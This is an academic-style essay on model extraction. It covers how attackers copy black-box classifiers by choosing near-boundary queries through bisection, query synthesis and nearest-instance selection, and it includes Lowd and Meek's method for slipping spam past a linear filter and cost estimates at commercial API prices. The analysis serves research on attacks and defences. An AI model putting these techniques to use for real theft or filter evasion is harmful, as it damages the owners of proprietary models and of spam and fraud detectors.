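# Model extraction with near-boundary queries built from training data

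## Model extraction and active learning

Model extraction is an attack on a machine-learning classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The attacker sends inputs to the classifier, records the labels it returns and trains a copy on the pairs. The attacker can query the original classifier, called the victim model, but cannot see its parameters. Many companies sell this kind of access, charging a small fee to label each record a customer uploads. Amazon charged $0.0001 per online prediction when Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared its service with Google's and Microsoft's in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019). With a successful copy, the attacker no longer has to pay for predictions. Extraction can also do damage when a model is useful only while it stays secret, as with spam filters and fraud detectors.

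The cost of the attack depends on the number of queries, and some queries reveal much more than others. An attacker with a rough copy of the model can already guess the victim's label for most inputs. The doubtful inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the victim's label changes. An attacker with no data has to construct such inputs from scratch, but one with labelled examples from the model's domain (such as patient records for a diagnostic classifier) can use them to choose queries. Methods for doing this come from active learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how to learn from few labels. Active learning is much older than the attacks on commercial prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2016.

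### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment. A server holds a victim model f from a class of models F, such as all linear classifiers on d features. The attacker knows the class but not which model in it the server holds. In each round, the attacker chooses an input x and receives only f(x). After at most q rounds, the attacker outputs a model g. The experiment succeeds if Err(g) ≤ ε, where the error function Err measures how far a model in F is from f.

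An attacker implements an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ against F if

Pr[Err(g) ≤ ε after at most q queries] ≥ γ, for every f in F,

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices. The words "for every f" matter. A method that copies most linear classifiers cheaply and fails on a few awkward ones does not qualify.

The definition assumes that the attacker knows the model class but receives only a label for each query. Many services also return a confidence score, which makes the attack far easier. Numerical answers can even allow exact recovery. A linear regression model on d features, for example, has d + 1 unknown coefficients, and each answer gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries recover the model exactly. This is 0-extraction with complexity d + 1 and confidence 1. A two-class label provides only one bit, so an attacker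 with q labels can distinguish at most 2^q models. The attacker therefore cannot recover real-valued parameters exactly, and the tolerance ε has to be above zero.

### Active learning and its three settings

A passive learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from the data distribution D. An active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled and sends them to an oracle, which returns the labels. In most active-learning work the oracle is a human annotator, whose time the learner tries to save, but in model extraction it is the victim model.

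Three settings differ in where the candidate inputs come from. In stream-based sampling, inputs arrive one at a time from D, and the learner immediately decides whether to ask for each label. In pool-based sampling, the learner has a fixed collection of unlabelled real inputs, the pool, and can score all of them before choosing one. In query synthesis, also known as membership query learning, the learner may construct any input, including inputs that D would never produce. Chandrasekaran and colleagues group stream and pool sampling under the name PAC active learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a model whose error is within ε of the best in its class.

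Query synthesis gives the learner the most freedom, but practitioners made little use of it for a long time because people cannot label meaningless examples. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, cite Lang and Baum's 1992 experiments on handwritten characters, in which the synthesised images often had no structure and looked meaningless to people. Answers to such queries are noisy. In language processing, researchers thought synthesis was infeasible until Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, presented what they describe as the first successful attempt.

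A victim model does not have this problem, because it returns a label for any well-formed input, however strange. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, already listed adversarial reverse engineering among the uses of query synthesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues accordingly take query synthesis as the right model of an attacker for whom no prior knowledge is assumed. An attacker with data also has a pool, and so can use either query synthesis or pool-based active learning.

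### What a chosen query saves

The saving is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the victim labels those below a threshold t as −1 and the rest as +1. The attacker wants a copy that disagrees with the victim on at most a share ε of inputs.

With randomly drawn labelled inputs, the attacker can place the copy's threshold at the smallest input labelled +1. The copy is then off by more than ε only if no input fell in the interval of length ε just above t. All n inputs miss that interval with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The attacker therefore needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) labels to keep this probability below δ, or roughly 3,000 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

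Binary search needs far fewer queries. The attacker queries 0.5, learns which half contains t, queries the middle of that half, and so on. After k answers, t lies in an interval of length 2^(−k), so log₂(1/ε) answers are enough to bring the error down to ε, and ten bring it below 0.001.

A pool gives almost the same saving without any synthetic inputs. The attacker collects 3,000 unlabelled inputs, sorts them and runs the binary search over the sorted list. The search finds the smallest input with the label +1 in at most 12 queries, and the resulting copy is the same as one built from all 3,000 labels. The attacker still needs the 3,000 inputs but far fewer labels, which suits someone who has plenty of data and pays only for predictions.

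The saving depends heavily on the target, however. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite Dasgupta's result that the number of labels an active learner needs ranges from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε. If a victim model answers +1 only on a short interval somewhere in the line, and that interval holds slightly more than a share ε of the inputs, the attacker cannot begin bisecting until a query lands inside it. Finding the interval blind takes on the order of 1/ε queries, but a single labelled example of the rare class makes the search unnecessary. This is perhaps the plainest reason why a seed set, the labelled examples that the attacker holds at the start, could be worth having. Some synthesis algorithms assume a seed set, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that using randomly generated examples instead may make these algorithms perform worse.

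### Halfspaces and two measures of error

In d dimensions the counterpart of the threshold is the halfspace, a linear two-class classifier that labels an input by the side of a hyperplane on which it lies. In symbols,

f_w(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩),

where w is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the hyperplane, ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates, and the sign of zero counts as +1. The margin of an input is |⟨w, x⟩|, its distance from the hyperplane. (For a whole data set, "margin" usually means the smallest such distance.) A near-boundary query is a query with a small margin. Since w is secret, the attacker can only estimate the margin, typically with the current copy in place of the victim.

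Active learning still needs fewer labels than passive learning in this setting. Passive learning of a halfspace needs on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) labels, plus a term for the confidence. Active learning needs about d log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors, under assumptions on D. For example, it is enough for D to be log-concave, as Gaussians are.

Error has two common meanings here. Let w be the victim's normal vector and v the copy's. The geometric error is the distance between them, ‖w − v‖₂. If the angle between them is θ, this distance equals 2 sin(θ/2), which is close to θ when θ is small. The generalisation error is the probability that the copy mislabels an input drawn from D, Pr[f_v(x) ≠ f_w(x)]. In extraction, the victim's label counts as correct even when the victim is mistaken, because the attacker wants a copy of the victim.

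For data spread equally in all directions, the two errors increase together. The classifiers disagree on a share θ/π of inputs, so a geometric error of 0.0001 means about three disagreements in 100,000. Real data may not follow this pattern. If the inputs form two clusters with a wide gap between them, a copy whose hyperplane tilts by many degrees may still agree with the victim on every input. If the inputs crowd around the boundary, even a slight tilt causes many disagreements. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge the problem but seem to have been unsure how common it is. They wrote that there is "oftentimes" no direct correlation between the two errors in their 2019 text, and "sometimes" in the conference version.

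Which error measure an attacker can use depends on the data they have. An attacker who knows nothing about D cannot sample from it, so they cannot estimate generalisation error. Geometric error does not depend on D, but it does depend on the secret w, so only an experimenter who holds both models can compute it. In their halfspace experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues stopped when geometric error fell below a threshold, which a real attacker could not do, but they report comparable results from stopping when the copy no longer changes. An attacker with real inputs can measure error more directly by setting some aside, querying the secret model on them and counting how often the copy disagrees. This estimates generalisation error, which is also the error that matters to anyone who wants to use the copy on ordinary inputs.

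### From learner to attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues link model extraction to active learning through an observation with a very short proof. Query complexity is the number of oracle answers a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability. If a query-synthesis learner for the class F has query complexity q(ε, δ), then there is an ε-extraction attack against F with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.

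In the proof, the attacker runs the learner and forwards each of its queries to the server, which returns f(x), as the learner's oracle would. The learner uses no samples from D, so the attacker does not have to supply any. The run is therefore the same as an ordinary learning run, and with probability at least 1 − δ it produces a model with error at most ε, as a successful attack requires.

Results in learning theory thus apply directly to security. In 1993, Kushilevitz and Mansour published an algorithm that learns Boolean decision trees by synthesizing queries. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of input bits, the number of tree nodes, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and the corresponding attack has the same bound. For halfspaces, an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues takes roughly 2d log(1/ε) queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the resulting attack a confidence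 of 1, based on experiments rather than a theorem.

They also assert the converse, that extraction from labels alone is equivalent to query synthesis, but give no argument. It follows from the definitions, because an attacker who can achieve every ε and every confidence 1 − δ against F is a query-synthesis learner for F.

The proof assumes that the victim belongs to F, answers every input and always gives its true label, so it does not cover servers that perturb labels or reject unusual inputs. As stated, it also does not cover pool-based learners, though the same simulation works for them if the attacker can fill the pool. The guarantee then applies to generalisation error under the distribution the pool came from. If the attacker's images come from a different kind of camera than the victim's customers use, the copy may be accurate on the attacker's images but not on the customers'.

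*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses the same link to cast doubt on published attacks. If extraction and active learning are the same problem, an attack that needs very few queries is also an active learner that needs very few labels. Extraction papers have reported copying a BERT text classifier with around two thousand queries, but the active-learning literature reports weaker results in comparable settings. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* attributes the reported success mostly to data the attacker already had. If that is right, experiments in which the attacker starts with a lot of data can greatly overstate what the queries contribute.

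### Two learning methods classed as attacks

Chandrasekaran and colleagues mostly study attackers without data, but in section 7.1 they briefly describe two methods for attackers who have some. In the method of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015), from *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*, the learner uses labelled data to synthesise a point close to the decision boundary and then queries the real instance closest to that point. In the method of Awasthi and colleagues, the learner queries points close to examples from the data distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call both methods "attacks" and state that they require access to "some subset of the original training data", a stronger condition than either learning method imposes.

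The passage appears under the heading of equivalence queries, although neither method uses them. In an equivalence query, a learner submits a whole model and asks whether it is correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test either method in their experiments, which use other algorithms.

Both papers are about learning, and neither attacks a deployed model. Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce the supervision a learner needs from a human oracle, using the speed of query synthesis without producing queries that the human cannot recognise. Awasthi and colleagues proved theorems about which classes of functions can be learned efficiently when the learner may query only inputs near real ones, and they too had human labellers in mind. Treating these methods as attacks means replacing the annotator with a victim model. The simulation argument justifies this substitution, but the substitution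 removes the original motive for realistic queries, because a victim model returns a label for gibberish just as it does for a photograph. Any benefit to an attacker has to come from elsewhere, for example from concentrating queries in the region where the copy will have to work.

Wang and colleagues' method starts with a synthetic point and queries a real one near it. With patient records, the learner might blend a sick patient's record with a healthy patient's, find the actual patient who most resembles the blend, and ask about that patient. In Awasthi and colleagues' method, the learner would instead change a few entries in a real patient's record and ask about the resulting synthetic record, which may not describe any actual patient. Wang and colleagues' method therefore needs a pool dense enough to contain a real record near the blend, while Awasthi and colleagues' method needs only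 the examples and the freedom to edit them.

The two approaches also differ in how their queries relate to the boundary. Wang and colleagues target the boundary from the start, but lose some precision when they substitute the real instance. Awasthi and colleagues require only that a query lie near an example, wherever that example is. A local query helps locate the boundary only when the small change flips the label, which means the boundary passes between the original and edited inputs.

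## Locating the decision boundary from labelled examples

If an attacker has one positive and one negative example, and the victim model gives each its known label, the straight segment between the two inputs must cross the model's decision boundary. Two such inputs form an opposite pair. The attacker can find a crossing point by bisection, the same halving search that finds a threshold on a line.

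### Bisection and its cost

Let x₋ and x₊ be the pair and L the distance between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (x₋ + x₊)/2. If the victim labels it positive, it replaces x₊, and if negative, it replaces x₋. In both cases the two ends still have different labels, so the boundary still crosses the segment between them, which is now half as long. After b answers the segment has length L/2^b. To bring this down to ε, the attacker needs

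b = log₂(L/ε)

answers, rounded up. The crossing lies somewhere on the remaining segment, so every point of that segment is within ε of the boundary. No cleverer choice of points on the segment can guarantee a lower cost, because each label provides only one bit.

The search takes few queries because their number grows only logarithmically with the distance between the two starting examples and with the precision required. Making the result ten times more precise takes three or four more queries, and starting with a pair twice as far apart takes one more. An attacker therefore gains little by looking for two examples that are close together, and having an example of each class matters much more.

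Suppose the victim labels an input (x₁, x₂) positive when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 3.2, and the attacker holds a negative example, (0, 0), and a positive one, (4, 4). The segment between them is 5.66 long and crosses the boundary at (1.6, 1.6), which the attacker does not know. The attacker queries the midpoint, (2, 2), and gets a positive answer, then (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), both negative, then (1.75, 1.75) and (1.625, 1.625), both positive. After these five answers, the crossing must lie between (1.5, 1.5) and (1.625, 1.625), a piece 0.18 long, or 1/32 of the segment.

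The attacker could also skip the search and use the plain midpoint, (2, 2), as a near-boundary input. This requires no answers from the victim, but the point lies 0.57 from the boundary, while the midpoint of the final piece lies 0.05 from it. The plain midpoint's distance depends on what the victim's threshold happens to be. It would be zero if the threshold were 4, and about 2.5 if the threshold were 0.5. The search uses five answers, but the attacker can also train the copy on them.

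A single crossing does not determine the boundary, because infinitely many lines pass through (1.6, 1.6). With d features, it takes d suitably placed boundary points to determine a hyperplane that need not pass through the origin. The methods below differ mainly in how they find the other points.

### From threshold networks to line searches

Bisection between examples comes from work on training neural networks. Baum presented a query-learning algorithm for small two-layer networks in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (1990), and gave the same results in a journal article, *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991). Each hidden unit in these networks is a halfspace, and the output unit combines their labels. Finding the weights from examples alone is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Baum proved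 that queries make this possible in polynomial time for networks with up to four hidden units, and for intersections of any number of halfspaces. He expected human experts to answer the queries.

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang's learner draws a positive and a negative example from the training set. Since the target network gives them different outputs, the hyperplane of at least one hidden unit must pass between them, and b queries locate a point p₀ on it to b bits of accuracy. The learner then shifts p₀ by various small vectors and, after each shift, finds the hyperplane again with a search slightly more complicated than bisection. With n inputs, n points on the hyperplane give n equations in n unknowns, whose solution is the unit's weights. The learner repeats this with other pairs to find other units, then computes the output weights by linear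 programming. If the victim is a single halfspace, the first round would extract it completely.

Lowd and Meek (2005) apply the idea to an attack in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker is a spammer who wants to get a message past a linear filter with as few changes as possible. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, which Lowd and Meek consider an easy requirement to meet in most domains.

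The attack begins by changing the blocked message's features one at a time to match those of the accepted one. The label flips after at most n queries for n features. The last feature changed, f, must then have a non-zero weight, and the messages just before and after the change have opposite labels and differ only in f. Bisecting the order of the changes would find such a pair in about log₂ n queries. A binary search on the value of f then finds an accepted input almost on the boundary.

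Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the attacker can set the size of f's weight to 1. Moving f back by one unit then gives an input whose score is almost exactly 1 below the filter's threshold. Starting from this input, the attacker tests every other feature i with a very large change in each direction and records a weight of zero if neither flips the label. Otherwise, the attacker runs a line search, changing the feature by exponentially growing amounts until the label flips and then bisecting to find the exact amount t. A change of t makes up the deficit of 1, so the size of the feature's weight is about 1/t. Lowd and Meek prove that this method recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε with polynomially many queries.

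The attacker needs the exponential steps because it has no pair of oppositely labelled examples along that feature's axis. An attacker with a larger seed set can connect many pairs of examples with opposite labels and go straight to bisection, but the resulting segments are not parallel to the feature axes and so no longer isolate one weight at a time.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on the query answers instead of measuring weights. They tried three strategies on two-class logistic regression models, and those that searched for points near the boundary did clearly better than training on uniformly random queries. The most efficient was adaptive retraining. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, finds new points near the boundary by line search, retrains and repeats.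 Each step of a binary search on the victim uses a query, so finding one new near-boundary point can take several.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept the rounds but dropped the line search. Their attacker draws a batch of random points, scores them with the current copy, and queries only the point whose score is closest to zero. Each chosen point takes one query, but how close it is to the victim's boundary depends on the copy's accuracy. Neither version uses real examples, since the first copy is built from random inputs.

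### Spreading points along the boundary

Repeatedly bisecting one pair produces a cluster of points around a single crossing, which gives little information about the boundary's orientation. Wang and colleagues, in *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*, sought synthetic points that lie close to the boundary and are also spread along it. Their strategy computes these points from the small labelled set alone, which is much faster than scoring a whole unlabelled pool.

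Schumann and Rehbein, who adapted the strategy to sentences, set out its steps. The learner averages the positive examples to get a centroid z₊, averages the negative ones to get z₋, and treats the two centroids as an opposite pair. It bisects the pair b times, which shortens it by a factor of 2^b. It then draws a random vector r and removes the part of r that points along the pair, an operation known as a Gram–Schmidt step. With u = z₊ − z₋, this gives

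r′ = r − (⟨r, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩) u.

The learner rescales r′ to a chosen length λ and adds it to the midpoint of the pair. The new point is

z = (z₊ + z₋)/2 + λ r′/‖r′‖.

The learner asks for the label of z, replaces z₊ or z₋ with z depending on the label, and repeats the sideways step until it has used n queries in total, b for the bisection and n − b for the spread. (In Wang and colleagues' full method, the oracle labels the real instance nearest to z.) The spread comes from a vector orthogonal to the pair, and the user chooses b, λ and n.

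A step at right angles to the line joining the pair is guaranteed to run along the boundary only if that line is perpendicular to the boundary. If the line makes an angle φ with the victim's normal vector, a step of length λ can change the distance to the boundary by as much as λ sin φ.

The example in the plane shows how much this can matter. After five answers the pair is (1.5, 1.5) and (1.625, 1.625), and the line between them happens to be perpendicular to the boundary. With λ = 1, a sideways step from the midpoint leads to about (2.27, 0.86), only 0.05 from the boundary. The victim labels this point negative, so it replaces (1.5, 1.5). The points in the new pair are about 1 apart, and the line between them runs almost parallel to the boundary. In the plane, the only direction perpendicular to that line leads almost straight across the boundary, so the next synthetic point lies about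 1 from the boundary. That is farther than the plain midpoint (2, 2), which took no queries to find.

This drift is limited. If the pair has length ℓ, the new point is √(ℓ²/4 + λ²) from each end and no farther than that from any point between them, including the crossing. This distance is also the length of the next pair. Over repeated steps, the length settles at 2λ/√3, or about 1.15λ, and it never exceeds that value if the initial pair is shorter. Synthetic points therefore stay within about 1.15λ of the boundary, whatever its shape, provided the labels are those of the synthetic points themselves. Bisecting until the pair is much shorter than λ is mostly wasted, because only the first sideways step starts from that short pair.

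In many dimensions, a typical step does much better than this bound. When the victim is a halfspace and the pair is nearly parallel to its boundary, a random direction perpendicular to the pair lies in a space of d − 1 dimensions, only one of which leads across the boundary. The drift per step is then around λ/√(d − 1), or about λ/7 for 50 features.

Schumann and Rehbein represented each sentence as a 50-dimensional vector from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that converts sentences into vectors and back. Wang and colleagues took a fixed number of points along the hyperplane, whereas Schumann and Rehbein stopped when a point's distance from the origin exceeded √50, about the distance expected under the distribution their autoencoder assumed, and then fitted a new boundary. They also tried a single sideways step per iteration, of random direction and length, which they expected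 to produce more varied points than several steps in the same direction. On film-review sentences, this variant scored higher than the original walk, whether the annotator labelled generated sentences or the nearest real ones. Less accumulated drift may also have helped, but three runs with one annotator are weak evidence for any explanation.

### The kernel version

A straight boundary is a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues also extended their strategy to kernel-based classifiers, such as kernel support vector machines, which separate the classes by a hyperplane in a feature space rather than in the input space. A map Φ sends each input into the feature space, and the kernel K(x, x′) gives the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ without the learner having to compute Φ. The paper's abstract mentions the extension but does not give its steps, so the account below is a reconstruction from the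 linear method.

Every point that the linear method synthesises can become a weighted sum of the labelled examples' images, z = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ). In a centroid, every example of the class has the same weight, and a midpoint averages the weights of its two ends. A random vector can be a sum with random weights. The Gram–Schmidt step and the rescaling need only inner products, which are sums of kernel values. The squared distance from z to a real input x is

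K(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so the learner can find the real instance closest to z without ever converting z into an input.

That conversion is often impossible. For the common radial-basis kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), K(x, x) equals 1 for every input. The images of all inputs in feature space therefore lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the midpoint between two different images lies inside it. No input corresponds to that midpoint, so an attacker cannot send it to the victim. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the general problem and point out that Tramèr and colleagues did not address it. Querying the nearest real instance avoids this problem, which is a reason to use real instances even when no human has to read them.

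### Where the search goes wrong

Bisection needs inputs that the attacker can vary continuously. Baum and Lang could not apply their method to functions defined only on zeros and ones, and had to extend the parity function to real-valued inputs before they could learn it. For linear classifiers with Boolean features, Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether changing a given feature can ever flip the label is NP-complete. Their line searches also require control over the features, which an attacker may lack if the service computes them from raw inputs. Adaptive retraining depends less on this control. When Tramèr and colleagues restricted it to raw inputs, they saw no major difference in accuracy for linear models.

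The boundary may also cross a segment more than once. When the labels at the two ends differ, the number of crossings is normally odd, and bisection finds one of them without indicating whether there are others. Repeating the search on the same pair finds the same crossing, so the attacker needs other pairs to find more. The segment between two points with the same label may also contain crossings, but bisection cannot start from such a pair.

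Baum and Lang acknowledge that an adversary could design a large network and a set of inputs for which searching between every pair of examples still misses necessary hidden units. The search worked much better on random networks. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, checking 10,000 pairs revealed at least 197 of the hyperplanes in each of five trials. If each pair took ten queries, the search would take 100,000 queries and cost $10 at the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used.

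Missed crossings matter less when the examples come from the distribution the copy will be used on. Baum and Lang's parity network for 200 bits has 200 parallel hyperplanes, one for each step in the number of 1s. Searching between 30,000 random pairs revealed only 46 of them, yet the resulting network was right on 99.7% of inputs. The 46 were the middle hyperplanes, where nearly all random inputs fall, because the number of 1s averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 7. Perhaps the best argument for starting from real examples is that pairs drawn from the data tend to find the parts of the boundary that affect generalisation error, and mostly miss parts that ordinary inputs seldom come near.

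Bisection finds a crossing just as quickly on a curved boundary as on a straight one, but the attacker's next step, along the tangent, moves off the curve. If the victim's positive region is a disc of radius R, a tangent step of length λ from the boundary ends √(R² + λ²) − R outside the disc. For R = 1, this distance is 0.02 when λ is 0.2 and 0.41 when λ is 1. Smaller steps keep the queries closer to the boundary but spread them along it more slowly.

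A curve has infinitely many tangents, so a learner that builds a copy out of hyperplanes must also choose which ones to use. Baum and Lang tested ways of choosing them on two interleaved spirals, with 194 training points and 576 test points. Adding a hidden unit for each tangent produced networks of 90 to 160 units that made 70 to 136 test errors. Rejecting units too similar to existing ones reduced this to 65 to 80 units and 47 to 72 errors. Choosing more carefully which pairs of examples to search between helped most, giving an average of 54 units and 29 errors. The learner first searched only between examples that no existing unit separated, and then between misclassified examples and nearby examples of the other class. An attacker with a seed set can choose pairs the same way by comparing the copy's labels with the known ones, which requires no queries.

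Seed labels can also disagree with the victim's. The attacker's labels may come from a doctor's diagnosis or a customer's complaint, and the victim misclassifies some examples. In the plane, suppose the attacker holds (1.8, 1.8) as a negative example, though the victim would label it positive, and pairs it with (4, 4). The victim then labels every midpoint positive, and the search closes in on (1.8, 1.8), which is 0.28 from the real boundary. A single false answer during a search has a similar effect, because the search permanently discards the half that contains the crossing.

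Wrong seed labels are fairly easy to detect. If the victim has given at least one positive and one negative answer during the search, it has labelled both ends of the final segment, so the segment crosses the decision boundary even if the seed labels were wrong. If all the answers agree, one end is still an unverified seed, and one more query at that seed shows whether the victim agrees with its label.

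The centroids in Wang and colleagues' strategy need the same check, even when every seed label is right. For a halfspace, an average of positive inputs is always positive. But if the positive examples form a ring around the negative ones, their centroid falls among the negatives. The two centroids then don't have opposite labels, so the attacker does better to start from two actual examples.

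## Querying the real instance nearest to the synthesised point

Wang and colleagues send the oracle the real instance in the pool nearest to the synthetic point, never the synthetic point itself. They designed this step, nearest-instance selection, for a human oracle. Hu, Wang and Yuan published an earlier conference version in 2012.

### Why human labellers needed real instances

Baum and Lang's *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used* describes 1992 experiments in which people answered the queries of Baum's algorithm about handwritten characters. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

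The algorithm had worked well on large random networks when a known target network answered the queries, so the algorithm was not at fault. Backpropagation did much worse on such networks. Baum and Lang ran it for 150 hours of computing time on networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, and with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, and it got stuck at solutions that fitted only 90% of the training data.

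People may have struggled because the images were unnatural, or because the queries were so close to the boundary. Angluin and colleagues cite cognitive psychology research which found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Querying a real instance avoids unnatural images but not this inconsistency, since a digit that someone wrote can also be ambiguous.

In Schumann and Rehbein's experiment with film-review sentences, the annotator could skip any sentence that was neutral or impossible to interpret. The annotator skipped 37% of randomly chosen sentences, 39% of those closest to the classifier's boundary, and 34% to 36% of those nearest to a synthetic point, so real sentences near the boundary gave little more trouble than random ones. The annotator skipped only 21% to 28% of the sentences that the autoencoder generated, but these were also much shorter,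 with a median of four or five words against nine or ten for the real sentences.

### What the step gives an attacker

When the oracle is a victim model, an attacker can usually query the synthetic point directly, without a pool of real instances. Real instances are still useful when the synthetic point doesn't correspond to any input, as can happen with kernels. They also help when the service computes features from raw text and the attacker cannot reconstruct text from the synthetic point, since a sentence from the pool already comes with its text. A real instance is also more likely to get past a server that rejects unusual inputs.

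Querying real instances may also help the attacker avoid the errors that matter. Angluin and colleagues define a "nonstrict" kind of success, in which the learner may give any label to an example if the oracle answered "I don't know" about it. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the final classifier's answer doesn't matter either. Similarly, an attacker need not care how the copy labels blurs if nobody will upload one. Real instances help here for the same reason as real starting pairs do, though the benefit is smaller for a halfspace, because a query anywhere near the hyperplane helps to locate all of it.

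### The loop and its cost

The attacker starts with a pool and a seed set containing both classes. In each round, it does the following:

1. It synthesises a point z from the labelled examples.
2. It finds the instance x in the pool that minimises ‖x − z‖.
3. It sends x to the victim and receives f(x).
4. It removes x from the pool and adds x, with its label, to the labelled set.

The attacker repeats these steps until it runs out of queries, then trains the copy on the labelled set. Removing x prevents repeated queries. Two synthetic points close together often have the same nearest instance, and querying it twice gives the attacker no new information. Schumann and Rehbein's synthesis steps don't use the copy to choose the next point of a walk along the boundary, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain it after every answer.

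Uncertainty sampling, the standard pool-based method, needs no synthesised point. The learner scores every instance in the pool with its current copy, queries the one with the smallest margin and retrains. With a linear copy, scoring n instances with d features takes about nd multiplications per round. Comparing the synthesised point z with every instance also takes about nd, and Schumann and Rehbein accordingly describe the computation for both methods as proportional to n.

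Wang and colleagues attribute their method's speed to the synthesis, which explains only why step 1 is fast. Step 2, the search, becomes fast if the attacker indexes the pool beforehand. One index works for every round because distances between inputs don't depend on the copy, whereas the scores in uncertainty sampling change whenever the copy does. Trees can find exact neighbours quickly in a few dimensions, but high-dimensional data usually need approximate methods. The speedup is less clear with a kernel, because each distance to z requires a kernel value for every labelled example that contributes to z, which is about as much work as scoring the instance with a kernel classifier.

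Selection time matters little to most attackers, who care more about how much each answer improves the copy. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) timed uncertainty sampling on a pool of 640,000 images with precomputed features. Choosing examples up to a budget of 2,000 labels and training the classifiers took 45 seconds in total.

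### Accuracy for a given number of answers

Wang and colleagues report that nearest-instance selection was significantly faster than pool-based uncertainty sampling and achieved similar accuracy across several real-world data sets. If the same held with a victim model as the oracle, the method would need roughly as many queries as uncertainty sampling to produce an equally good copy.

In a more favourable test, Schumann and Rehbein started with only two labelled phrases, "good movie" and "bad movie", and a pool of 1.2 million sentences. They used each method to select 500 sentences for annotation, then trained a linear classifier on the labels and tested it on 814 sentences. The two nearest-instance methods reached the highest F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall), ahead of uncertainty sampling, random choice and generated sentences. Uncertainty sampling did poorly at first, which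 they attributed to the tiny seed set, but caught up later.

Generated sentences did better than real ones when they measured annotation time instead of the number of annotations, because the annotator needed a median of 1.4 to 1.9 seconds for each generated sentence and 4.1 seconds for a real one. This time saving doesn't matter for extraction, where the victim model labels every query quickly and the attacker pays per query. However, skipped sentences counted towards the 500, and a victim would have labelled them too. Since the annotator skipped more than a third of the real sentences and fewer of the generated ones, the results with a victim might be quite different.

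The labels in this experiment also suggest that real instances were often far from the points they replaced. Sentences chosen at random from the pool had 2.6 positives for every negative. When the annotator labelled sentences generated from the points that Wang and colleagues' strategy synthesised, the ratio was 1.2, about what one would expect near the boundary. When the annotator labelled the nearest real sentences instead, the ratio was 2.4, almost the same as for random choice.

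### How far the real instance can be from the boundary

For a halfspace, a simple bound limits the damage. Let w be the victim's unit normal vector and c its threshold, so that the distance of an input x from the boundary is |⟨w, x⟩ − c|. For a synthetic point z and its nearest instance x,

|⟨w, x⟩ − c| ≤ |⟨w, z⟩ − c| + |⟨w, x − z⟩| ≤ |⟨w, z⟩ − c| + ‖x − z‖.

The real instance's distance from the boundary is at most the synthetic point's distance from the boundary plus the distance between the two points. This bound is often very loose, because only the part of the displacement perpendicular to the boundary changes the distance to it.

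In the planar example, the plain midpoint (2, 2) is 0.57 from the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 3.2. Suppose the nearest instance in the pool is (2.3, 1.5), which is 0.58 from (2, 2). Under the bound, it could be as far as 1.15 from the boundary, but it is only 0.42 away, closer than the synthetic point. Most of the displacement from (2, 2) is parallel to the boundary, and the perpendicular component of 0.14 happens to be toward it. An instance equally far from (2, 2) but directly away from the boundary would be 1.15 from it, the maximum the bound allows.

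Bisecting first would have given the attacker the point (1.5625, 1.5625), only 0.05 from the boundary. In a sparse pool, however, the nearest real instance may still be (2.3, 1.5), which is 0.42 from the boundary, so replacing the synthetic point with it would lose the precision gained by bisecting.

Bisection that queries only real instances has the same limit. Suppose every midpoint has a real instance within a distance e, and the attacker replaces one end of the pair with that instance. The segment still crosses the boundary, but the new instance can be up to e from the midpoint, so a pair of length ℓ may next have length ℓ/2 + e. Repeating this guarantees only a length close to 2e. If the attacker instead keeps the synthetic midpoint and gives it the real instance's label, the pair's length halves each time, but the label may be wrong whenever the midpoint is within e of the boundary.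 In either case, there is little reason to bisect below the typical spacing between instances in the pool.

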